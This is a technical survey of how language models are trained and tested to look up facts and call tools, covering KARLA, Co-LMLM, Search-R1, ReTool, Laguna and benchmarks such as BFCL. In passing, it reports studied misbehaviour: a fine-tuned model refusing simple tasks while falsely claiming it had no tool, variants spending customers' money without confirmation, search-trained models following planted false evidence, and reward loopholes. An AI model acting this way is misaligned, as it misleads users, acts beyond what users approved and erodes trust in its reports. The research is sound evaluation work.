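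KARLA's clearest advantage appeared when the database contradicted what the model had learned. The researchers gave each of 400 entities the facts of another entity of the same type, so that Paris, for example, might receive London's population and area. Without retraining, the 4-billion-parameter KARLA model gave the new answer 96.1% of the time, compared with 87.3% for RAG. For the most famous quarter of the entities, KARLA stayed at 95.6%, while RAG fell to 77.8% because the model sometimes ignored its prompt and answered from memory. Teaching models the new facts by fine-tuning took hundreds of training steps.

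KARLA's main limitation is its fixed list of relations. New entities need no training, but adding a relation requires a new token and training examples. A version that spelled out relation names was about as accurate, but in up to 10.9% of its queries it named a relation that did not exist. KARLA also can't yet combine several lookups into one query. An ambiguous name can lead it to the wrong entry, but the PopQA evaluation hardly tested this problem because the researchers had replaced ambiguous names with exact Wikipedia titles.

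### Why lookup should scale better than memorising

Crespin and colleagues cite theoretical work by Houliston and colleagues (2025), *Provable benefits of in-tool learning for large language models*, as support for the view that lookup beats memorising when a model's capacity is limited. Other research they cite puts that capacity at roughly 2 bits per parameter. If a database has $N$ facts of $b$ bits each, a model that memorises them all needs at least

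$$P \geq \frac{N b}{2}$$

parameters for that purpose alone. For YAGO's 109 million facts, at an assumed 20 bits each (enough to pick one value out of a million), this comes to about 1.1 billion parameters. A model that looks facts up needs only to learn how to ask. At 4,096 numbers per token, 99 relation tokens take about 400,000 parameters. Doubling the number of facts doubles the first figure and leaves the second unchanged.

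The PopQA results fit this argument. Without lookups, accuracy rose from 16.4% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 27.3% for the largest. With KARLA, it rose only from 78.6% to 80.6%, so the smallest model was nearly as accurate as one 13 times its size.

But this argument concerns storage, which is not what limits the largest models on common facts. By the same estimate, a model with a trillion parameters could hold YAGO about 900 times over. Lookup is still useful to such a model for facts that are rare, private or recent, or that need a source. The formula also leaves out the work of building and searching the database, and the tokens and time each query takes. The model also needs some knowledge to write a query, as KARLA's dependence on descriptions shows.

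### From tidy triples to open search

Triples work well for simple facts such as a birth date, but not for explanations such as why a treaty failed. Feldman and colleagues' model, Co-LMLM, replaces LMLM's triples with any short span of text that answers a question. The model writes a single token to start a lookup, and the software uses the model's hidden state at that token as the query. This takes about 2 milliseconds, compared with 29 for a version that writes out a question, and it finds better answers. The drawback is that people can't read the query, though they can still see the returned text and its source.

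With 360 million parameters and Wikipedia as the training text, Co-LMLM scored 34.2% on FactScore, while a rebuilt and improved LMLM scored 22.9%. Feldman and colleagues then trained a version on web text and ran a fairer comparison with RAG than the original one, since both models had seen the same text:

| Model, 360 million parameters | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
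| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary model with RAG | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with RAG | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

RAG still scores more than 30 points higher than inline lookup on T-REx and also leads on TriviaQA, while inline lookup does better on obscure subjects and on the short, difficult questions in SimpleQA Verified. The two methods work well together. Co-LMLM scores 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the benchmark is meant to test what a model remembers, and this comparison is between a small model with a database and a large model without one.

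Co-LMLM's main weakness was finding the right fact. In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, it got 45 wrong. In 32 of those cases the lookup returned the wrong result, in 12 the model never looked up the fact it needed, and in only one it mishandled a correct result. Forcing a lookup before every answer fixed 101 errors across the full set of 1,399 questions but introduced 63 new ones.

*Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) used open web search, which is messier still. It trained models from scratch on web pages with search queries and results inserted mid-text, again with the results masked. A small annotator chose where to search, and a filter kept a result only if it shared enough words with the text that followed. This test takes much less computation than Toolformer's, which needed a language model to score every call. Each query came from the preceding text alone, so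 the method didn't need a corrector like LMLM's.

They compared these models with ordinary ones that had used the same computing power, on eight sets of questions with live web search. They ran the comparison before fine-tuning, after ordinary chat training that included some searches, and after training with many more searches. Each cell gives the search-trained model's accuracy, then the ordinary model's. Scoring differed before and after fine-tuning, so only the two numbers within a cell are comparable.

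| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After chat training | After search-heavy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 24.8 / 7.5 | 22.2 / 16.5 | 26.2 / 22.4 |
| 1.4 billion | 30.3 / 18.6 | 27.8 / 20.4 | 36.0 / 33.1 |
| 3.3 billion | 32.0 / 23.9 | 33.7 / 27.5 | 39.4 / 36.9 |

In the first and last columns, the advantage shrinks as the models grow, and fine-tuning on many search examples removes most of it. It doesn't shrink in the middle column, so the trend is not settled. When a stronger model wrote the queries for both 3.3-billion-parameter models, the ordinary one did better. The software forced the first search in every test, so the scores don't measure whether the models would have searched on their own.

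Another of their experiments shows that a model trained only on perfect search results learns to rely on search results too heavily. They trained a 360-million-parameter model on ideal results, which always contained the fact the text needed. When given ideal results again in testing, it predicted text far better than a model trained on ordinary results, with a perplexity of 5.03 against 7.44. With real searches it did worse than the other model, with a perplexity of 10.07 against 7.78, and answered fewer questions correctly.

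That trust is useful in KARLA, where someone maintains the database and an edit should take effect at once, but it is risky on the open web, where a page can be wrong or malicious. Ponkshe and colleagues found that their search-trained models were more likely than ordinary models to follow planted false evidence.

KARLA's PopQA scores also somewhat overstate how well it would handle users' questions. PopQA's questions come from triples in Wikidata, which is YAGO's main source, so the database's relations fit nearly every question. Users ask many questions that 99 relations can't cover.

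None of these four projects trained a model with more than 8 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of the largest current models. KARLA's approach is already attractive for a company with a small model, a well-kept product or drug database and a fixed set of relations, especially if facts change often and every answer needs a source. For open-ended questions, the evidence favours having the model write search queries and training it on results as messy as those it will get in use.

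## Training chat and reasoning models to call tools

Toolformer, LMLM and KARLA learned to insert calls into running text, whereas chat models and coding agents learn from conversations in which an assistant calls tools to do what a user asked. Training often has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the assistant's turns in recorded conversations. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks with live tools, and a reward makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely.

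### What one training example contains

Suppose a user asks an office assistant to cancel Friday's budget meeting. A training example for this task holds the whole exchange, in the form the chat template gives it:

| Part | Content | Does the model learn to write it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Definitions of `find_events` and `delete_event`, and a rule to confirm before deleting | No |
| Request | Cancel Friday's budget meeting | No |
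| First call | `find_events` with Friday's date | Yes |
| Result | Event 17, at 14:00 | No |
| Check | A question asking whether to delete the 14:00 meeting | Yes |
| Confirmation | The user's agreement | No |
| Second call | `delete_event` with number 17 | Yes |
| Result | Success | No |
| Reply | A sentence saying that the meeting is off | Yes |

Loss masking removes every "No" row from the objective, so the training code must find where each assistant turn begins and ends. Qwen's chat templates don't mark these boundaries. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, rendered the conversation step by step to find the tokens that each assistant turn adds.

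Poor starting values for new special tokens can make this training unstable. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding models whose new tokens for turns, reasoning and calls started with random values. The 33-billion-parameter model trained normally, but training the 226-billion-parameter model was unstable because the new tokens' values didn't match those of ordinary tokens. Poolside then set each new token's values to the average of those for the ordinary tokens that spell its name, and trained only the model's input and output layers for the first 100 steps. This gave the most stable training and the fewest malformed calls.

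### Where the conversations come from

Developers generate most of this data with other models. Kovalenko and Redchych describe several public collections. ToolLLM gathered thousands of real web APIs and searched for multi-step solutions that use them. ToolACE and APIGen generated both the tools and the dialogues, then kept only examples that passed checks on format, execution and meaning.

For Laguna, Poolside turned recorded changes to public software projects into tasks. Each task contains the project as it was before the change, a description of the problem and hidden tests. The tests must fail on the unchanged code and pass with the original programmer's solution. After further filtering, about 236,000 changes yielded 30,000 to 60,000 tasks. An open-weight teacher model attempted such tasks, and the records of its attempts became training conversations.

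The mix of training examples matters as much as the quality of each one. When Poolside trained its model on early versions of its mix, the model sometimes skipped or garbled its reasoning if a request came without tools. Poolside fixed this by balancing tools, reasoning and conversation length across subjects. It also added 1.3 billion tokens recorded in other companies' harnesses, which differ in their tools, how they plan, and how they shorten long histories. K2-Horizon mixed call formats for a similar purpose.

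### Learning when not to call

Some training conversations need to end without a call so that the model learns when not to make one. In these conversations, either the request needs no tool or none of the available tools can serve it. Kovalenko and Redchych showed that such examples can easily teach the model the wrong behavior.

Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned on 5,976 conversations from a simulated office and 15,001 from public collections. About 780 of the public conversations contained stock refusals, such as a claim that no suitable tool was available. After training, the model solved 99.4% of new office tasks. But on BFCL it answered 374 of 400 simple requests without calling a tool, and 255 of those answers included a false claim that it lacked the tool it had been given.

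They then removed 1,751 public conversations with refusals. The model called tools again, but now it also called them when none fitted, because every remaining public conversation contained a call. When asked for an external rate of return, for example, it used a tool that computes the internal rate. Two further versions added examples of declining. The first used examples in which the necessary tool was missing from the list, and the second used 1,500 "near misses", in which the available tools were on the right topic but couldn't do the job.

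The last two columns of the table come from 547 tasks in an online shop whose tools never appeared in training. The last column counts purchases, cancellations and refunds that the model made without the user's confirmation.

| Training data | Correct calls on BFCL | Correctly declined on BFCL | Shop tasks solved | Unconfirmed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 88.0% | 88.8% | 74.4% | 7 |
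| Unfiltered | 31.4% | 95.8% | 79.0% | 37 |
| Refusals removed | 84.8% | 75.0% | 82.6% | 24 |
| Refusals removed, missing-tool examples added | 87.0% | 75.0% | 77.9% | 42 |
| Refusals removed, near misses added | 86.7% | 89.6% | 73.9% | 64 |

Training on missing-tool examples did not help the model handle BFCL's unsuitable requests, which always come with a plausible-looking tool. Near-miss examples, which include such a tool, restored the original model's ability to decline, but they also made the model more likely to spend a customer's money without asking. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that practice in judging whether a tool fits made the model better at deciding when to call one but less likely to ask for confirmation first.

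The researchers paired right actions with wrong ones and tried three training objectives that make the wrong action less likely. None of the three beat continued supervised training on good examples when the model was tested on new kinds of office task or in the shop.

These models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. A larger model may generalise better from the same data. Size mattered within the study, where removing refusals lowered Qwen3-1.7B's rate of correct declines from 81.2% to 35.4%. A builder should train on examples of each decision the model has to make, including asking and confirming, and test on tools from outside the training data.

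### Self-training without demonstrations

Training doesn't always require a teacher model. In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct produce its own examples. The prompt described a calculator, a Wikipedia search and a translator but included no sample calls.

The untrained model could use the tools. One problem was to find the total cost of treating a broken arm. Without tools, the model priced a half-hour visit at $45 instead of $150 and gave a total of $477, although its own figures add up to $377. With the calculator, it wrote a single correct expression and got the right answer, $482.

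Overall, however, access to tools lowered accuracy on every test but PopQA, whose questions are about obscure subjects, out of four tests. The larger 70-billion-parameter version improved on mathematics, from 66.0% with its best prompt without tools to 75.1% with tools, but fell from 88.8% to 77.7% on TriviaQA.

To create training data, Luo and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter model on questions from TriviaQA and GSM8K and kept the conversations that ended in a correct answer. They tried two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning used all the correct conversations, whether or not the model had called a tool. Preference fine-tuning used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. It took pairs of responses to the same question, one correct with tools available and one wrong without them, and made the correct response more likely relative to the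 wrong one. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the test set, then the share of questions on which the model called a tool.

| Version | TriviaQA | GSM8K | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 77.5% | 63.2% | 41.1% | 31.6% |
| Tools, no training | 75.0%; 14.5% | 58.4%; 10.3% | 38.3%; 16.9% | 33.1%; 37.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.9%; 7.3% | 61.3%; 4.6% | 40.6%; 7.9% | 35.3%; 35.5% |
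| Preference fine-tuning | 73.9%; 17.3% | 57.1%; 11.2% | 37.8%; 18.5% | 33.5%; 38.0% |

Supervised training made the model more selective about making calls. It halved the calls on the first three tests but barely reduced them on PopQA, where searching helped. This selectivity depended on keeping conversations without calls in the training data. When Luo and colleagues trained only on conversations with calls, the call rate on GSM8K validation questions rose from 7.2% to 75.2%, and accuracy fell from 64.2% to 48.6%.

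Preference training slightly raised the call rate on every test and lowered accuracy on three of them. One likely reason is that the preference pairs included questions on which access to tools had helped but none on which it had hurt. The pairs also covered only the model's first response, so the model got no practice in using a tool's result. A version that covered the whole conversation, and included the tool's output in the training objective, did no better overall.

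A correct answer is also weak evidence of a good tool call. Filtering for correct answers keeps pointless searches when the model could have answered without them, and it leaves no examples of tasks the model never solves.

### Reinforcement learning with calls inside the reasoning

Reinforcement learning repeats the cycle of attempting and checking throughout training, so the examples change as the model improves. The model also learns from failed attempts. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to search while reasoning. In each attempt, or rollout, the model reasons and writes a query between two tags. The software then pauses generation, runs the search and inserts the passages between another pair of tags. This repeats until the model writes an answer in answer tags or reaches the limit on actions. A program then gives a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches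 the correct one and 0 otherwise.

If the model stops without writing a query or an answer, the software adds a sentence that marks the action as wrong and prompts the model to think again.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, applied the same loop to mathematics, with Python code as the call. One of their examples concerns coins of 1, 10 and 25 cents. A greedy method always takes the largest coin that fits, and the question asks for how many amounts from 1 to 1,000 cents this uses the fewest coins. In condensed form, the model's attempt was:

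| Part | Written by | Counts in the update? |
|---|---|---|
| A plan to test the amounts with code | Model | Yes |
| A script that uses `greedy` without defining it | Model | Yes |
| `NameError: name 'greedy' is not defined` | Software | No |
| A remark that the functions must be in the same script | Model | Yes |
| A corrected script | Model | Yes |
| `42: (9, 6)` and results for a few other amounts | Software | No |
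| The final answer, 610 | Model | Yes |

The result for 42 cents means that the greedy method needs nine coins (25, 10 and seven 1s), but six are enough (four 10s and two 1s). The final answer is correct, so the whole attempt earns a reward of 1. A wrong answer would have earned −1.

The training algorithm has to turn that reward into changes to individual tokens. GRPO, a common choice, has the model attempt each question $G$ times and measures how far each reward $r_i$ lies above or below the group's average:

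$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If one of four attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage $A_i$ of 1.73 and each failed attempt gets −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. *Tool-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) therefore kept only questions that the starting model solved in 20% to 80% of its attempts.

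The algorithm then changes the model to increase

$$\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t} \sum_t m_t \min\big(\rho_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Clipping limits the benefit of moving that ratio far from 1, which keeps updates small. The mask $m_t$ again leaves out tool output. Without the mask, training on a successful attempt would also teach the model to write the search engine's passages or the interpreter's output itself.

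ReTool and most of Search-R1's experiments used PPO, an older algorithm with the same clipping. PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected reward instead of comparing attempts at the same question.

### What the ablations show

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on two sets of questions and tested them on seven, with a copy of Wikipedia as the search engine. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the average shares of exact answers were:

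| Method | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, no search | 20.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, no search | 27.6% |
| One search before answering (RAG) | 30.4% |
| Search-R1 without masking | 34.3% |
| Search-R1 | 43.1% |

Masking added almost nine points. The gain over RAG was largest on questions that require several facts. The score rose from 58.5% to 63.8% on TriviaQA, but from 29.9% to 43.3% on HotpotQA and from 5.8% to 19.6% on MuSiQue. This suggests that the model had learned to use one search to prepare the next. A base model with 3 billion parameters showed little sign of this, scoring 4.9% on MuSiQue compared with 4.7% for RAG.

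ReTool's comparison separates supervised training from reinforcement learning. The supervised stage, or "cold start", used written solutions in which a model had replaced calculations by hand with code and its output. The researchers kept those that still reached the right answer. This needs little data: according to *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026), which reused it, the set has 2,000 samples. The tests were two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition:

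| Training of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | – |
| Cold start with code | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Text-only cold start and reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Cold start and reinforcement learning, both with code | 67.0% | 49.3% |

The full method took 400 training steps, compared with 1,080 for the text-only version. The full method outscored the better of the two partial versions by 26 points on the first test and 13 on the second. During reinforcement learning, the average response shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000 as short scripts replaced long calculations.

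The cold start helps but is not essential. *ToRL* (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to base models specialised in mathematics, with no supervised examples of tool use. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, 14 points more than a model given the same kind of training without tools. Newer models have long overtaken all these scores, so the comparisons within each study matter more than the scores themselves.

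### Chained calls and second attempts

Toolformer could not chain calls or revise a search. In a reinforcement learning rollout, the model writes its second call with the first result already in its context. If the chain ends in a correct answer, the training update makes all its steps more likely, so no one has to write an example of the chain in advance.

The same applies to recovery from errors. A failed search followed by a better one can earn the full reward. Feng and colleagues stress that ReTool received no explicit training in correcting code. This is a little less surprising given that the cold start used long reasoning records, which probably contained other kinds of self-correction.

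Returning error messages is essential for this. Without the `NameError`, the model would have had no clue that a function was missing.

### What a reward for the final answer leaves out

In the coin example, every token the model wrote shares the credit for the correct answer, including the script that crashed. A single outcome can't show which step helped. Some developers therefore add smaller rewards or penalties for the calls themselves:

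| System | Reward for the outcome | Reward or penalty for calls |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 1 or 0 | None |
| ReTool | 1 or −1 | None |
| Tool-R1 | 1, 0.5 or 0, as judged by a small model | Up to 0.3 for code that parses and 0.3 for code that runs |
| Laguna | 1 or 0 | −0.1 for a malformed call or for quitting too early; −0.05 on the tokens of a call that causes an error |

Extra rewards can compete with the goal of solving the task. In Tool-R1, a wrong answer with flawless code earns 0.6, more than a partly correct answer whose code doesn't parse. Zhang and colleagues still report a gain of about 10% on GAIA, a benchmark of realistic office and web tasks. Feng and colleagues left out any reward for working code to avoid such loopholes. Poolside's penalties are small compared with the reward for solving the task, and the one for tool errors applies only to the step that failed.

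None of these rewards penalizes a call that works but isn't needed. By the end of training, ReTool used code on nearly 98% of questions. In one published example, it ran a script to find the remainders of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 after division by 7. Jin and colleagues also found that their model searched more as training went on, though those searches raised its scores. A small penalty per call would discourage useless calls, but too large a penalty would teach the model to guess.

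Training can also break down. Search-R1 learned faster with GRPO than with PPO, but its reward collapsed after many steps of GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter base model's final average was 35.0% with GRPO and 43.1% with PPO. For the other three models compared, GRPO scored about one point higher than PPO, so the risk depends on the model and on when training stops.

The model may also forget rules the reward doesn't measure. Poolside found that without specific training in following instructions, the model broke rules in the system message on over half of its agent tasks. It received no reward for those tasks, however good its code was. The company added conversations in which the assistant solves the task while obeying explicit constraints.

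### Reasoning and calls in a 2026 coding model

ReTool places its calls inside one continuous chain of reasoning, whereas in Laguna each call ends the assistant's turn. When reasoning is switched on, Laguna's chat template opens a new reasoning block before every response, so the model can reason about each result before it makes the next call. All its earlier reasoning stays in the context, which uses more tokens but keeps the reasons for a call available when the result arrives.

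Poolside trains Laguna with reinforcement learning on software repair, command-line work and mathematics with code. The reward comes from a project's own tests, a check of the machine's final state, or an exact match with the correct number. Like Zhang and colleagues, Poolside drops tasks that the starting model always or never solves. It samples the harder remaining tasks more often.

Poolside trains its model in the same harness that customers use, with the same tools and template. A formatting difference as small as a missing line break between training and deployment can noticeably harm performance, so after every step Poolside's software renders the history with the production template and checks that the result exactly matches the recorded text.

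The finished models can work through long tasks, and Poolside's tests allowed up to 500 steps. The larger model solved 74.6% of SWE-bench Verified and the smaller one 69.9%, compared with 79.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These scores don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the supervised data, and the leading commercial models may be trained differently.

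## Testing whether calls are reliable

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified record whether an agent finished each task. When it fails, the score doesn't show whether the agent skipped a necessary call, wrote one the parser couldn't read, or asked the wrong question. A test of tool calling should therefore record five results for each request:

| Question | Example of a failure | How to check |
|---|---|---|
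| Did the model call a tool when it should, and only then? | It guesses tomorrow's weather | Compare its decision with a label on the request |
| Did the call parse? | A quotation mark is missing | Compare the raw output with what the parser found |
| Did it match the schema? | A required date is missing | Run a schema validator |
| Were the tool and the values right? | It asks about Paris, Texas, for a user in France | Compare with a reference call, or inspect what the call changed |
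| Did the final answer improve? | A search turns a right answer into a wrong one | Run the same request without tools |

The test also needs requests that should not lead to a call. *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) has 2,500 requests that need a call and 500 that don't. The 500 include requests that need no tool, requests that need a different tool, and requests slightly beyond what the tool can do.

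### Scoring the trigger decision

Suppose a test has 100 requests, 60 of which need a tool, and the model behaves as follows:

| | Model calls | Model doesn't call |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed | 48 (true positives, TP) | 12 (false negatives, FN) |
| Tool not needed | 2 (false positives, FP) | 38 (true negatives, TN) |

Precision is the share of calls that were necessary, and recall is the share of necessary calls that the model made. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

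$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{48}{50} = 96\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{48}{60} = 80\%$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 87\%$$

F1 ignores true negatives. If 60% of test requests need a tool, a model that calls one for every request would have 60% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 75%, so a builder should report precision and recall as well.

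Now suppose that 48 of the 50 calls parse and 45 of those match the schema. Schema accuracy, the share of detected calls that pass validation, is then 45/48, or 94%. If 2 of the 45 valid calls were unnecessary and another 5 had a wrong tool or value, only 38 of the 60 requests that needed a tool (63%) got a correct call. This is much lower than either the F1 or the schema accuracy.

To get these numbers, the builder has to keep the model's raw output. If an API can't parse a call, it may return the call as ordinary text, and a test that used only the API's response would record no attempted call.

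Papers can define the same terms differently. Xu and colleagues define recall as the share of requests for which every necessary tool and argument was right, which would be the 63% in this example. *ARCHER* (2026) computes precision and recall over individual calls instead of requests, which suits tasks with many steps. It also checks that each recorded calculator result matches what the calculator returns, which would catch results the model made up.

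### Comparing with the same model without tools

A label such as "tool needed" is partly a guess, because one model may know an answer that another has to look up. *To Call or Not to Call* avoids the guess by running each request without the tool, with a forced call, and with the model free to choose. In one test, seven models described 500 entities from real chat logs, with web search as the tool. The table gives factual accuracy from 0 to 1 for four of the models, with the share of requests that used search in parentheses. The last column uses the better of the first two results for each request.

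| Model | No search | Always search | Model chooses | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

GPT-5.5 searched for about a third of the entities and gained nothing on average. Mistral's model never searched, although searching would have helped. The last column somewhat overstates what better decisions could achieve, because decisions made in hindsight also benefit from lucky answers and scoring errors.

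For gpt-oss-120b, search improved 44% of the 350 descriptions that were poor or middling without it and worsened 32% of the 150 that were already good. The version without tools should be tested with the prompt that works best for it, because Jacovi and colleagues showed in their 2023 comparison that a weak baseline can make a useless tool look helpful.

For tasks with several calls, *ToolGate* (2026) makes the model answer immediately before and after each call, then labels the call as helpful, harmful or without effect. The image-processing agents it tested made many calls with no immediate effect. But this method undervalues a search that only prepares for the next one.

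### How BFCL checks a call

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard checks most single-turn calls without running them. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe a method based on abstract syntax trees. A parser turns the call into a tree with the function's name at the top and a branch for each argument, then compares it with a reference that lists acceptable values. Suppose the reference is `get_weather(city="Beijing", unit="celsius")` and both arguments are required:

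| Model's call | Verdict |
|---|---|
| `get_weather(unit='celsius', city='Beijing')` | Pass: order and style of quotation marks don't matter |
| `get_weather(city="Beijing")` | Fail: a required argument is missing |
| `get_weather(city="Beijing", unit="celsius", days=1)` | Fail: the function has no such argument |
| `get_weather(city="Peking", unit="celsius")` | Fail, unless the reference also accepts "Peking" |

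This is fast and gives the same verdict every time. The current version, BFCL V4, which Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind it, announced in July 2025, also covers longer tasks. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation of a testing toolkit, lists 5,106 samples, which fall into these groups:

| Group | Samples | Weight in the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic: web search and memory | 665 | 40% |
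| Multi-turn conversations, some with a missing function or argument | 800 | 30% |
| Live: single-turn requests contributed by users | 1,351 | 10% |
| Non-live: single-turn requests written for the benchmark | 1,150 | 10% |
| Hallucination: requests that no available function can serve | 1,124 | 10% |

Another 16 samples don't count towards the score. In one hallucination test, the user asks for the area of a triangle, but the only available function computes body mass index. It takes weight and height as arguments, so a model might mistakenly fill them in.

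The weights make the overall score very different from accuracy on simple calls. In EvalScope's example run, which used ten samples per subset, Qwen-Plus scored 52.1% overall. It scored 85% on both single-turn groups and 95% on the hallucination tests, but 37.5% on multi-turn conversations and 35.8% on agentic tasks.

Recent models still fail parts of BFCL. In a July 2026 audit, MiniMax-M2.7 officially passed 25 of 50 multi-turn conversations. That result covers one model and one part of the benchmark, so it can't be compared with an overall score and doesn't show how the leading models of late 2026 rank.

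### What the verdicts miss

Checking a call's syntax tree doesn't test whether the model would have understood a real result, or whether the user got what they wanted. Checking the outcome has its own problems. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), the audit that included MiniMax-M2.7, three experts read complete records of 496 tasks from four benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92, including 40 of the 200 BFCL tasks.

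Of the 25 official failures in those 50 BFCL conversations, 20 occurred because the simulated system ended in a different state from the reference. Some were real failures, such as a skipped action, while others came from differences in punctuation or in fields irrelevant to the task.

Benchmarks also scored some failures as passes. In τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, a user asked to return two orders and the agent transferred the user to a person without processing the returns. The benchmark passed the agent because the database had not changed and the scoring rules didn't require the return. Vaghasiya and colleagues offer their own benchmark, so they have an interest in finding faults in others. But anyone can repeat their check by reading a sample of passes and failures before trusting a score.

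### Replaying requests through another provider

Several companies may host the same open-weight model, and its tool calls can differ between them. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* looks for such differences in Kimi K2. It sends the same 4,000 requests, with the same conversation history and tool definitions, to each provider. It then compares the results with those of Moonshot AI's own service in two ways:

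1. It compares trigger decisions. A true positive means that both services called a tool, and a false positive means that only the other provider did. Precision, recall and F1 follow as before.
2. It validates the arguments of every call the provider returned and computes schema accuracy.

Two results from November 2025 show why both measures are necessary. The precision and recall in the table can be calculated from the published figures, because F1 is twice the number of shared calls divided by the total number of calls from both services.

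| Provider and model | Official calls | Provider's calls | F1 | Precision | Recall | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq, K2 0905 | 1,274 | 1,042 | 69.5% | 77% | 63% | 100% |
| Chutes, K2 Thinking | 1,958 | 3,657 | 68.1% | 52% | 98% | 83% |

Groq's calls were all valid, but it missed more than a third of the calls the official service made. Chutes made nearly all of those calls, plus about 1,700 that the official service did not make. Schema accuracy would not have revealed Groq's missed calls, and F1 alone would have made the two providers look alike.

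However, the test measures agreement with a reference, which may itself be wrong. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, which adapts the test, stores the official service's decision in a field named `should_call_tool`. If that service wrongly skipped a search, a provider that made the search would lose points.

Moonshot AI's own service, the reference for other providers, also gives inconsistent results. Across repeated runs of K2 Thinking, the average F1 between runs was only 76%. With about 1,958 calls per run, that means roughly 940 of the 4,000 decisions changed from one run to the next. Moonshot AI therefore accepts any provider that scores above 73% for K2 Thinking, or above 80% for K2 0905, for which its own service averaged 84%.

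The method is good at detecting when a deployment has changed a model's behaviour, as it did when a developer first ran Kimi K2 on vLLM. It doesn't show whether the model calls tools well. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader successor that also tests sampling settings, image input, long answers and software repair.

### Fifty calls in a row

Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. If each call succeeds with probability $p$, errors are independent and the agent can't recover, the probability that all $n$ calls succeed is $p^n$. At 99% per call, fifty calls give

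$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

so about 40% of such tasks contain at least one failed call. At 95% per call, only 8% of tasks would be free of errors.

Retries help if the software or the model notices the failure. Let $d$ be the share of failures that someone detects and $r$ the chance that a second attempt works. With one retry, the success rate per call becomes

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,d\,r$$

| Assumption | Success per call | All 50 calls succeed |
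|---|---|---|
| No retries | 99% | 60.5% |
| All failures detected, retries work 99% of the time | 99.99% | 99.5% |
| Half detected, retries work 99% of the time | 99.495% | 77.6% |
| Half detected, retries work half the time | 99.25% | 68.6% |

A parser or validator detects malformed calls, and many tools report an error for a value they can't use. A valid call with a plausible but wrong value doesn't trigger a retry, so wrong values make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

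Real errors are rarely independent. If one tool is down, every call to it fails, and the failures are concentrated in a few tasks. More than 60% of tasks would then finish without errors, even at the same average error rate. But one wrong customer number can also make every later call fail. Measuring success on whole tasks is therefore better than calculating it from the error rate per call. Tool-Veritas, a benchmark by Vaghasiya and colleagues, records success at the first attempt separately from success after a repair, which shows how much an agent depends on retries.

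### Running each task several times

The same model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, distinguish three measures. For a task on which each attempt succeeds with probability $\rho$:

| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | One attempt succeeds | $\rho$ |
| pass@k | At least one of $k$ attempts succeeds | $1-(1-\rho)^k$ |
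| pass^k | All $k$ attempts succeed | $\rho^k$ |

Pass@k may be appropriate for an agent that can try again and recognise a good result, but pass^k is the relevant measure for an assistant that issues refunds.

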